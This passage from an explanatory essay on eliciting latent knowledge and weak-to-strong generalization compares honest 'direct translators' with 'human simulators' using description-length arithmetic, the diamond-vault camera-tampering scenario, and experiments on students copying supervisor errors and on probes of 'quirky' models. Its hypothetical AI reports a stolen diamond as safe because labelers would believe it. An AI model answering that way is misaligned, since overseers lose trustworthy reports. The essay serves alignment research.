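That condition is a problem for classifiers, because averaging two standard output layers for yes-or-no questions generally doesn't give another such layer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train a weighted average of k output layers, which adds an error term proportional to 1/√k. They tested this with 100 output layers on four language datasets, using a small GPT-2 model to supervise larger ones. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, but the gains were smaller than the misfit. They attribute this gap largely to the students' inability to represent the truth exactly.

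Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both the convexity condition and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Their inequality averages over many possible training runs of the supervisor and the student, but without those two assumptions it has an extra term that can cancel the gain. This term is zero if the student's answers equal a kind of average over the supervisors it could have learned from. The student then gains by removing the variation between those supervisors.

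In Xu and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 and Qwen language models, students that learned from several supervisors' combined answers had lower losses than students with one supervisor, mainly because their variance was lower. Larger students also had lower bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over training runs. So the gains in practice don't all come from averaging, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect a student to correct a mistake its supervisors share.

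Other explanations rely on restrictions that developers can remove. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), most existing theories assume that the student has greater capacity than the teacher, trains under heavier or different penalties, or stops training before it has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. Stopping early can produce large gains. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes two-layer networks and finds that, for one simple kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. For other targets and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

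The misfit theorem requires a convex set, and circuits below a fixed size don't form one. A circuit that averages the outputs of two others generally has to contain most of both, which can put it over the limit. This might not matter much in practice, since Charikar and colleagues tried three kinds of non-convex set and the gain still matched the misfit. It matters more whether a circuit within the limit can copy the labelers' mistakes, which depends on how many gates that takes.

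## Whether copying mistakes requires a model of the person who made them

A circuit can copy the labelers' mistakes without containing a model of a labeler. Two circuits that give the same probabilities have the same log loss, however they compute them. If labelers overlook chairs behind sofas, training could produce a circuit that works out what a person would notice at a glance, or one that counts the chairs and leaves out any behind a sofa. The second circuit doesn't represent a person, but it gives the labelers' answer for every room in the training set.

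### Three models with the same training loss

Two other models can fit the labels as well as the human simulator does. A translator with exceptions reports what the world model contains, except on a list of question types where it gives the labelers' usual wrong answer. A table of hard-coded facts lists what people say about each kind of scene, right or wrong, without any translation or reasoning. Christiano expected strong pressure for speed to favor hard-coded facts over running a model of a human.

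Which of the three has the shortest description depends on how varied the questions and the mistakes are. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct translator takes 10,000 bits to describe, each kind of mistake adds 200, the simulator takes 30,000, and each entry in the table of facts takes 50. A translator with exceptions for k kinds of mistake then takes 10,000 + 200k bits, which is less than the simulator when k is below 100.

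| Kinds of scene | Kinds of mistake | Translator with exceptions | Human simulator | Table of facts | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 12,000 bits | 30,000 bits | 7,500 bits | Table of facts |
| 5,000 | 10 | 12,000 bits | 30,000 bits | 250,000 bits | Translator with exceptions |
| 5,000 | 400 | 90,000 bits | 30,000 bits | 250,000 bits | Human simulator |

The table of facts needs an entry for everything people answer questions about, while the list of exceptions needs entries only for their mistakes. The simulator stays the same size however many mistakes people make, because one account of what people notice covers all the mistakes.

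A preference for speed changes the ranking. If simulating a labeler takes a billion steps per question, translating takes a million, and looking up an answer in a table takes a thousand, the lookup table ranks first in all three rows.

The threshold of 100 kinds of mistake is the difference in length between the simulator and the translator, divided by the length of one exception. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's length depends only on the human's picture of the world, while the translator's can keep growing as the AI's picture moves further from the human's. If the translator took 25,000 bits, the threshold would drop to 25 kinds of mistake. They also consider training a separate question answerer for a single narrow topic, such as locating diamonds. A translator for that topic needs only a few human concepts, but a simulator still needs the whole human model. If that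 translator took 500 bits, it could have 147 exceptions and still be shorter than the simulator.

The 30,000-bit estimate is for a simulator that describes a person from scratch. Christiano's earlier estimate of 1,000 bits was for one that reuses the model of people already in the world model. Christiano and colleagues also expect such reuse, but they concentrate on a question answerer that builds its own model of people, because blocking reuse wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

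### A few habits or a long tail

A translator with an exception for every kind of mistake in the data fits every label, as the simulator does. With 50 kinds of mistake, the translator takes 20,000 bits, 10,000 fewer than the simulator. More data can reduce this difference only by adding new kinds of mistake.

Many of those new kinds of mistake will be rare. A translator that gives a wrong label a probability of 1/32 loses 5 bits on it, so a 200-bit exception saves as many bits as it takes once 40 labels contain the same mistake. Suppose labelers make 30 common kinds of mistake and 2,000 rare kinds that each appear twice. Exceptions for the common kinds take 6,000 bits. An exception for a rare kind would take more bits than it saves, but the 4,000 wrong labels from rare kinds add 20,000 bits of loss. The translator's total is then 36,000 bits, not counting the loss from hedging on correct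 labels. A simulator that predicts all the mistakes takes 30,000 bits. The simulator can therefore have the lower total even when far fewer than 100 kinds of mistake are common enough to justify an exception.

This affects how developers should clean their labels. Suppose labelers make 120 common kinds of mistake, so that the translator with exceptions takes 34,000 bits and the simulator is shorter. Removing half of the wrong labels at random would probably leave all 120 kinds in the data. Correcting every instance of 40 kinds leaves 80, which reduces the translator to 26,000 bits and makes it the shorter model. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if a small number of labels determine whether training produces an honest model or a simulator, developers could look for labels with an unusually large influence on questions where the two give different answers, then discard them or label them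 again more carefully.

Recording who wrote each label can also favor a general model of people. If 20 labelers have 10 different bad habits each, a translator needs 200 exceptions and takes 50,000 bits, while a simulator takes 36,000, including an extra 300 to describe each labeler. The Alignment Research Center found a similar difficulty with a proposal to train on judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators. Developers would tag each judgment with its place in the series and hope that the model extrapolates to the truth. Because the model has to copy the earlier evaluators' errors, the center expected the simplest solution to be an explicit model of how the labels were produced. Such a model would behave badly when asked for more care than any evaluator in the process could have taken.

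### A tampered camera that never appeared in training

The three models can give the same answers throughout training but different answers afterwards. Suppose every camera in the training footage worked properly. Later, a robber makes the vault's camera show a recording of the diamond on its pedestal, then steals the diamond. The world model predicts the theft, and someone asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

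| Model | How many chairs, with one of three behind a sofa (common in training) | Is the diamond on its pedestal? (tampering never in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Three | No |
| Translator with exceptions | Two | No |
| Human simulator | Two | Yes |
| Table of facts | Two | Depends on which entry it treats as closest |

The translator with exceptions has no exception for tampered cameras, so it reports the theft. The simulator predicts that a labeler would believe the recording, so it doesn't report the theft. If the training data had included examples of undetected tampering labeled "yes", the translator would have learned an exception for that too, and all three models would fail to report the theft.

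An exception can also cover more than the mistakes that produced it. Suppose labelers overlook chairs behind sofas, curtains, cupboards, doors and tables. Five separate exceptions would take 1,000 bits, but a single rule to report only what shows on camera might take 400. Both fit the labels equally well, so a preference for short descriptions selects the single rule. In the vault, the theft doesn't show on camera, so a model following that rule doesn't report it. The model gives the same answer as the simulator without modeling anyone's beliefs. The translator with exceptions is safer on new questions only if its exceptions cover little beyond the mistakes that produced them.

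Developers might be able to detect simulation by staging cases close to the limit of what people can see. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, taking one second the first time and half a second the next. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing unusual. A direct translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts. A simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts but safe in the tenth. Sam Marks proposed penalizing models whose answers jump like this when the world has barely changed, but it is difficult to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses a fact, so a direct translator's answers would jump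 too.

### The best inference from visible evidence

A model can miss what the cameras don't show without copying how people reason. Christiano and colleagues arrived at such a model while looking for better labels. In their proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws a person could think to exploit in the camera. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A model that simulates the observer reaches the same wrong conclusion, so training on the operator's labels penalizes it.

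Another model could do well on these labels by inferring as much as it can from the actions and the predicted footage, using human concepts but not human habits of thought. It could check all hundred flaws and find the ninth. Christiano and colleagues argue that this model would give wrong answers in training only where the predictor also failed to detect the tampering, and there the direct translator would be wrong too.

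A model that answers by inference with human concepts fails when an attack depends on something humans don't understand. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a fact about transistors that people don't know lets an attacker corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Inference with human concepts gives no sign of tampering, so the model reports that the diamond is safe. The direct translator reports the tampering because the predictor has already inferred it. Christiano and colleagues still call such models "human simulators" for convenience, although these models don't reproduce what any actual person would conclude.

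Some, but not all, human mistakes in the labels also raise the best-inference model's loss. Suppose a third chair is behind a sofa and one of its legs is visible in a mirror. The labeler overlooks the leg and writes "two". The best-inference model detects the leg and answers "three", so its loss is high, like the direct translator's. If nothing in the footage reveals the chair, the best-inference model answers "two" and matches the label, while the direct translator still answers "three".

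Suppose 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, 2% because labelers overlooked visible evidence and 3% because none was visible. If each model hedges all its answers by the fixed amount that minimizes its loss, the direct translator's loss is 0.286 bits per question and the best-inference model's is 0.141. A simulator that predicts every mistake has a lower loss than either. But the best-inference model can also learn exceptions, and it needs them only where people overlook visible evidence.

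This can make it the shortest model that fits the labels. Suppose it takes 20,000 bits, fewer than the simulator takes, because it doesn't have to describe how people's attention fails. Suppose there are 80 kinds of mistake, 60 of which involve things the footage doesn't show.

| Model | Exceptions needed | Total description |
|---|---|---|
| Translator with exceptions | 80 | 26,000 bits |
| Best inference with exceptions | 20 | 24,000 bits |
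| Human simulator | None | 30,000 bits |

With fewer than 100 kinds of mistake, the translator with exceptions still beats the simulator. But under the same assumptions, it loses to best inference, which also says the diamond is safe, once more than 50 kinds of mistake involve things hidden from the cameras. A preference for speed would count against best inference, since checking every possible explanation of the footage takes a lot of computation.

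### What "must" means in the claim

Every model that reaches the lowest loss reproduces its labelers' mistakes if they are predictable and common enough in training. The model could compute those answers with a list of exceptions, a table, inference from visible evidence or a model of a person. Christiano argues that enough data always leads to the simulator, but he compares it only with a translator that never copies a mistake. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the best predictor of the labels always includes a model of the labeler. This becomes plausible when the mistakes are too varied for any shorter set of rules to reproduce, but a labeler with three bad habits doesn't make such a model necessary.

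A trained model might also combine several of these mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that starts with one way of representing the world and later adds another. Its question answerer might translate facts stored in the first form but simulate people for facts stored in the second, because learning a second translation would take more bits.

If part of the model is a translator, developers may be able to use it. Christiano and colleagues hope to make honest translation so useful for scoring well in training that even a dishonest model would rely on it, alongside shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. They put the chance of making it that useful below 50%. If they succeeded, people with AI assistance would learn both the translation and the shortcuts, use both to score well in training, and then drop the shortcuts when they want true answers. For a translator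 with a list of exceptions, this would mean keeping the translator and deleting the list.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could still usually recover the correct answer. One would expect this from a translator with a single exception, but it doesn't rule out a simulator, whose world model also contains the correct answer.

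## Whether trained models copy their supervisors' systematic errors

The model with the lowest possible loss reproduces every labeling mistake it can predict, but real training doesn't reach that model. Developers have a limited number of labels, go over them a few times, and usually start from a network that has already learned a lot from other data. We therefore need experiments to tell whether a trained model copies its supervisor's mistakes, and so far the results depend heavily on the kind of mistake.

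### What a network learns first

Neural networks can fit labels that contain no pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes training several standard networks on a dataset whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new data.

However, *Memorization in image classification* (2026) credits Arpit and colleagues (2017) with finding that networks often learn simpler structure before they fit noise. Suppose that 5% of the chair counts in a training set are typos. At some point the network has learned to count chairs but hasn't yet memorized the typos. Stopping training at that point, which is called early stopping, gives a model that is more accurate than its labels.

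A simple case shows why stopping training early may not keep a model from learning systematic errors. When a linear model starts at zero and learns by gradient descent on squared loss, we can split the labels into separate patterns in the inputs. After t steps, the model has learned a share 1 − (1 − s)ᵗ of each pattern, where s is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the inputs vary more along that pattern. With s = 0.1, the model has learned 96% of a pattern after 30 steps. With s = 0.001, it has learned 3% after 30 steps and needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. Typos are spread over many weak patterns, so stopping after 30 steps leaves most of the typos unlearned.

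That formula does not depend on whether a pattern is true. Chairs in plain view change a picture more than a chair visible only as a leg in a mirror, so "count the chairs in view" may well be the strong pattern and the hidden chair the weak one. If so, the model learns the labelers' habit first, and stopping training early preserves it.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

The best-known experiments on copying use one model to supervise another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

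Their main measure is the share of the performance gap the student recovers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the first student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

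| Task | Training | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, all turned into yes-or-no questions | Two passes over the data, stopping early according to held-out weak labels | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles (predict the best move) | Five passes, no early stopping | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Passing labels up through two models of intermediate size |
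| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | One pass, no early stopping | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination, so they weren't simply copying them. The results were poorest on the third task, the one developers use to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models that know more than people do.

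The students' pretraining text contained plenty of correct human answers to similar questions, so fine-tuning may only have reminded them of those answers. A future model might lack this advantage. To check whether the gains depended on it, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right on 56.6% of images. The student was a linear layer on top of a network that had learned from images without any labels. Trained on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels, the student was right on 64.2% of images. A fully supervised version was right on 74.9%, so the student closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and that version. The gains therefore don't depend entirely on text the student has already read.

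### How much of the error the students copied

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the reply-preference task, a student much larger than its supervisor often became more accurate on the true answers at first and then less accurate, well before it had seen all the training data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorizing individual labels. It was learning how the supervisor tends to go wrong, as the argument from log loss predicts. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the supervisor's labels should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor.

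Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on the reply-preference task, and about 15 more on the language datasets, than training to the end. But Burns and colleagues found the best moment by checking against the true answers, which developers don't have for the questions that matter. When they instead stopped where the student best predicted held-out weak labels, they lost about 10 of those 15 points.

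When label errors are random, the more accurate model still scores higher on held-out labels. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 86% of the labels, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 77%. But if the 5% are predictable mistakes, a model that always tells the truth agrees with 95% of the held-out labels, while a model that copies every mistake agrees with 100%, so choosing the model with the highest agreement selects the copier. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which includes tests on language models, also advises against training the strong model for too long.

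Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

For yes-or-no questions the relation is exact. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Where it is wrong, they are opposites. If the supervisor's accuracy is w and the student repeats a share b of its mistakes, then

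student's accuracy − agreement = (1 − w)(1 − 2b)

On yes-or-no questions, a student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with its supervisor only if it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student then agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time and is right 78.5% of the time. Some of that 60% may not be copying, because a hard question can lead each of them to the wrong answer independently, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

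Larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues were surprised, because they had trained the students to imitate their supervisors and larger models have more capacity to do so. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because a language model has read very little about how small language models go wrong but an enormous amount about how people do. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiments and the problem they care about, and they expect future models to find human errors much easier to imitate. In terms of the earlier argument, their students could predict only some of the errors, and training stopped long before the loss reached its minimum. The experiments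 test whether students copy errors, but not whether a student models its supervisor.

### Different mistakes at the same rate

Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes they controlled, to separate the kind of error from the amount. The cleanest experiment used the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k features. The student was a linear classifier that could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features that supervisor lacked. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000.

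Trained on these labels, the student was barely more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping some correct labels at random. The student trained on those was substantially more accurate than its labels. Both runs used the same student, the same training examples and the same number of wrong labels, and differed only in whether the student could predict which labels were wrong.

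A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor that used 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering almost exactly to the supervisor's original accuracy. For instance, if the supervisor had been right 80% of the time and the flips had lowered the labels' accuracy to 70%, the student would have reached about 80%.

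The argument should apply most directly under these conditions, since a linear classifier comes much closer to its lowest achievable loss than a briefly fine-tuned network does. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuned language models. For each dataset, the experiment used several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. One set had errors in random places, another on the longest questions, and a third on the shortest. A fourth had errors where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, and a fifth where that model was confidently right. The share of the gap the student recovered varied widely between the sets.

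The course of training also depended on the type of error. With labels from a real weak model, the student usually improved for a while and then began to learn the mistakes. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout. With errors on the longest questions, it learned the mistakes much sooner. Early stopping therefore helps against regular errors when the truth is easier to learn than the error, but a pattern of wrong answers to long questions is very easy to learn.

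The most extreme test added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could then predict every label, including the wrong ones, by copying that answer. It recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the added sentence. Because the student only had to repeat a word, the test shows how readily training finds a copying rule when one is available, but not how readily a network would work out what a person is likely to believe.

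Krestnikov's transformers, described earlier, were also less affected by random errors than by systematic ones. They were trained from scratch, so the difference between the two kinds of error isn't limited to fine-tuning.

Because a linear student inherits only the errors it can represent, the most accurate supervisor may not produce the best student. Li and Cai cite an experiment by Goel and colleagues (2025) in which the gains depended on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well student and supervisor complemented each other. For linear students, Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels developers need to choose between supervisors depends on a quantity that is always smaller than the number of supervisors, regardless of the size of the student's representation.

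### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The method that helped most on the language datasets makes it cheaper for the student to disagree. Ordinary training compares the student's probabilities with the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a second comparison, with the student's own answer rounded to a plain yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) × [log loss against the weak label] + α × [log loss against the student's own rounded answer]

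This is the same as training on a blended target that gives the weak label a weight of 1 − α and the student's own answer a weight of α. For the largest students α rose to 0.75. If the weak label is a certain "no" and the student leans towards "yes", the blended target is 75% "yes", so training pushes the student to be surer of its answer even though it contradicts its supervisor. For smaller students α stopped at 0.5, so the same disagreement gives a target split evenly between "yes" and "no".

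With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the extra term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer mistakes. In a few settings agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formula above means the student repeated fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes. But the extra term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little when student and supervisor were close in size.

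The confidence term contains no information about the truth, only about what the student already tends to say, so it helps if the student's first inclination is better than its supervisor's answer. The term's weight, α, starts at zero and takes the first fifth of training to reach its full value, so the student learns mostly from weak labels during that time. If the student has picked up the supervisor's systematic errors by then, the term makes it more confident in them. When the prompts contained the supervisor's verdict, the confidence term recovered only about 5% of the gap on average, though it did noticeably better on several datasets. A model that answers by predicting what people would say would be confident in those predictions, and the term would reinforce them.

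The rounding also requires outside knowledge of what share of the answers should be "yes". The method sets the cutoff between "yes" and "no" so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", because the datasets were balanced. For unbalanced datasets, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share from the weak model's predictions. In the blackmail example, where labelers missed 30% of the cases, that estimate would be 30% too low.

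Burns and colleagues tried several standard remedies for noisy labels, without useful results. A loss function designed to resist label noise did no better than the ordinary one. Adding random noise to the weak labels made it harder for the student to imitate the supervisor, especially early on, but didn't make the student more accurate in the end. They also tried to keep the student simple by penalizing large weights more strongly, randomly switching off parts of the network, and allowing only low-rank changes to each layer, but none of these helped significantly. This is discouraging because a general pressure towards simpler or smaller changes is the closest thing in these experiments to the priors that theorists discuss. However, they point out that such pressure might matter more for a student that was better at imitating.

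Another option is to leave out the questions on which supervisors are unreliable. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels for easy chess puzzles only, then tested them on hard ones. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had before any fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language datasets, large models trained only on easy questions often did well. Correct labels on easy questions remove the reward for copying mistakes, but they don't always teach a model to answer harder ones as well as it could.

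### What the middle layers still contain

A model that gives wrong answers may still compute the right ones internally, even when its training labels are random. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) trained networks on random labels with data augmentation, the routine practice of varying the training images. All but the last few layers learned useful features and didn't fit the random labels at all. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained networks on shuffled labels and found that a simple classifier applied to the outputs of their layers could predict the true labels better than the networks did.

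A probe is a classifier that takes a network's activations as input and tries to predict something from them, usually with a single linear layer. Burns and colleagues used probes to test how training on weak labels changes a student model's internal representations, and found that it made the correct answers easier to predict. A probe trained with correct labels on the original base model was right 72% of the time on average. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, a probe trained with correct labels was right 78% of the time. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

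Mallen and colleagues tested whether models copy systematic errors, using their models that err only when the prompt names "Bob". They built 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions, each with a rule for generating wrong answers. In one, a model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the rule bases the answer on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". In another, a model checks sums, and the rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters on each dataset, producing 96 fine-tuned models. The same models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" (not the Alice of the blackmail example).

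They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the hardest test, they trained a probe only on easy questions that named Alice and then used it on hard questions that named Bob. A probe that matched Bob's answers would score 0.53, and one that matched Alice's could score at most 0.87. Their best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the test didn't also change from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89% of the difference.

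Probes on the middle layers usually kept following the truth when the prompt changed from Alice to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The last layer still contained the truth, since a probe trained there with correct labels for Bob's prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as for Alice's. But the truth was harder to find there with correct labels only for Alice's prompts.

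Whether a model that copies human labelers would also represent the truth depends on why these models did. Detecting that the first digit is one too high requires working out the correct sum, which explains the result for the sums. But Bob's rule for sentences requires only counting negations, not understanding them, and the best probe still recovered 86% of the difference on that dataset. The likelier reason is that half the training required correct answers, so the model had to keep the ability to produce them for Alice. In Christiano's example, by contrast, every label about a hidden chair is wrong, so the model would keep track of the chair only if something else, such as predicting video, required it.

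The experiment shows that a model can represent both answers at once. Probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on Bob's labels also did not track the model's output when the prompt switched to Alice. This suggests the model still represented what Bob would answer while answering correctly. Bob is a one-line rule, not a person, so this is weak evidence about whether models simulate labelers.

Most of the models learned to predict the errors well. But on two datasets, about capital cities and book authors, the errors were hard to learn, and the scores for truth and error were nearly the same. The probes' results also depended on how the training was done. When training used 10 or more differently worded prompts instead of one, the average share the probes recovered from one of the models fell from 63% to 41%. It rose again when every prompt ended with the same question about factual correctness.

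Mallen and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't cover the possibility that a model uses a single mechanism on every question, one that doesn't track the truth but matches it wherever people can check. A human simulator is such a model, and training a probe on questions people can check would not favor the truth over the simulator's answers. A detector that looks for unusual internal activity might do better. Theirs picked out Bob's prompts with an AUROC of about 0.95 without having seen any examples of wrong answers, but it relied on those prompts triggering something different inside the model, and a simulator uses the same mechanism on every prompt. *Split Personality Training* (2026) pursues the same aim by training a second persona inside the model to report on the model's knowledge, instead of using an outside probe.

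### Training without human labels

If human labels carry human mistakes, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data. Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set by

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

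where the first part is a sum of log probabilities, α sets its weight, and a contradiction is, for example, marking two different answers to one sum as correct. Without the second part, giving every question the same label would score well. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradiction, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers the score, less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck. Finally the developers fine-tune the model on the labels it found.

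With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this search matched fine-tuning on correct labels, both at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is more interesting here because the search could have settled on what people commonly believe instead of the truth. With an 8-billion-parameter version, the search fell moderately short of training on correct labels.

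On a third dataset, where the task is to say which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, the method beat fine-tuning on human labels by a wide margin. This result is limited evidence about systematic errors. Each human training label came from one person, and the answer key was the majority vote of four. A single annotator disagrees with a majority partly because of random error, so a method that avoids random error will score higher. Any mistake that annotators share is also in the answer key, so it counts as correct.

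Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test questions, and the labels they wrote for 48 examples were right only 53.8% of the time. The label-free method reached 80%, the same as with correct labels, while prompting the model with the 48 human examples did much worse. This result shows that poor labels can fail to bring out an ability the model has. It doesn't test whether the model copies annotators' errors, because so few labels, almost half of them wrong, gave it little chance to learn the annotators' habits.

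The method fails when the model doesn't already have the concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because nothing in its idea of a good poem involves the sun. People's instructions often contain preferences like this, which someone has to supply.

They also used the method at scale, labeling 5,000 pairs of replies with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on those labels, then trained an assistant against it. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained from production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, built from Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so the scores measure agreement with that model's standards.

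Labels can be easy to predict from one another without being true. Labeling by "what most people would answer" also makes them predictable, and a model pretrained on human writing has learned that rule well. On TruthfulQA the labels mostly matched the truth, but somebody had already written down the correct answers to those questions, and the model had probably read many of them. Mallen and colleagues got a less favorable result from two older label-free methods, which look for a direction inside the network that separates statements from their negations. Used on easy questions that named Alice, each method recovered 54% of the difference on Bob's hard questions. Used on all the data at once, as their inventors intended, they recovered 15% and 36%.
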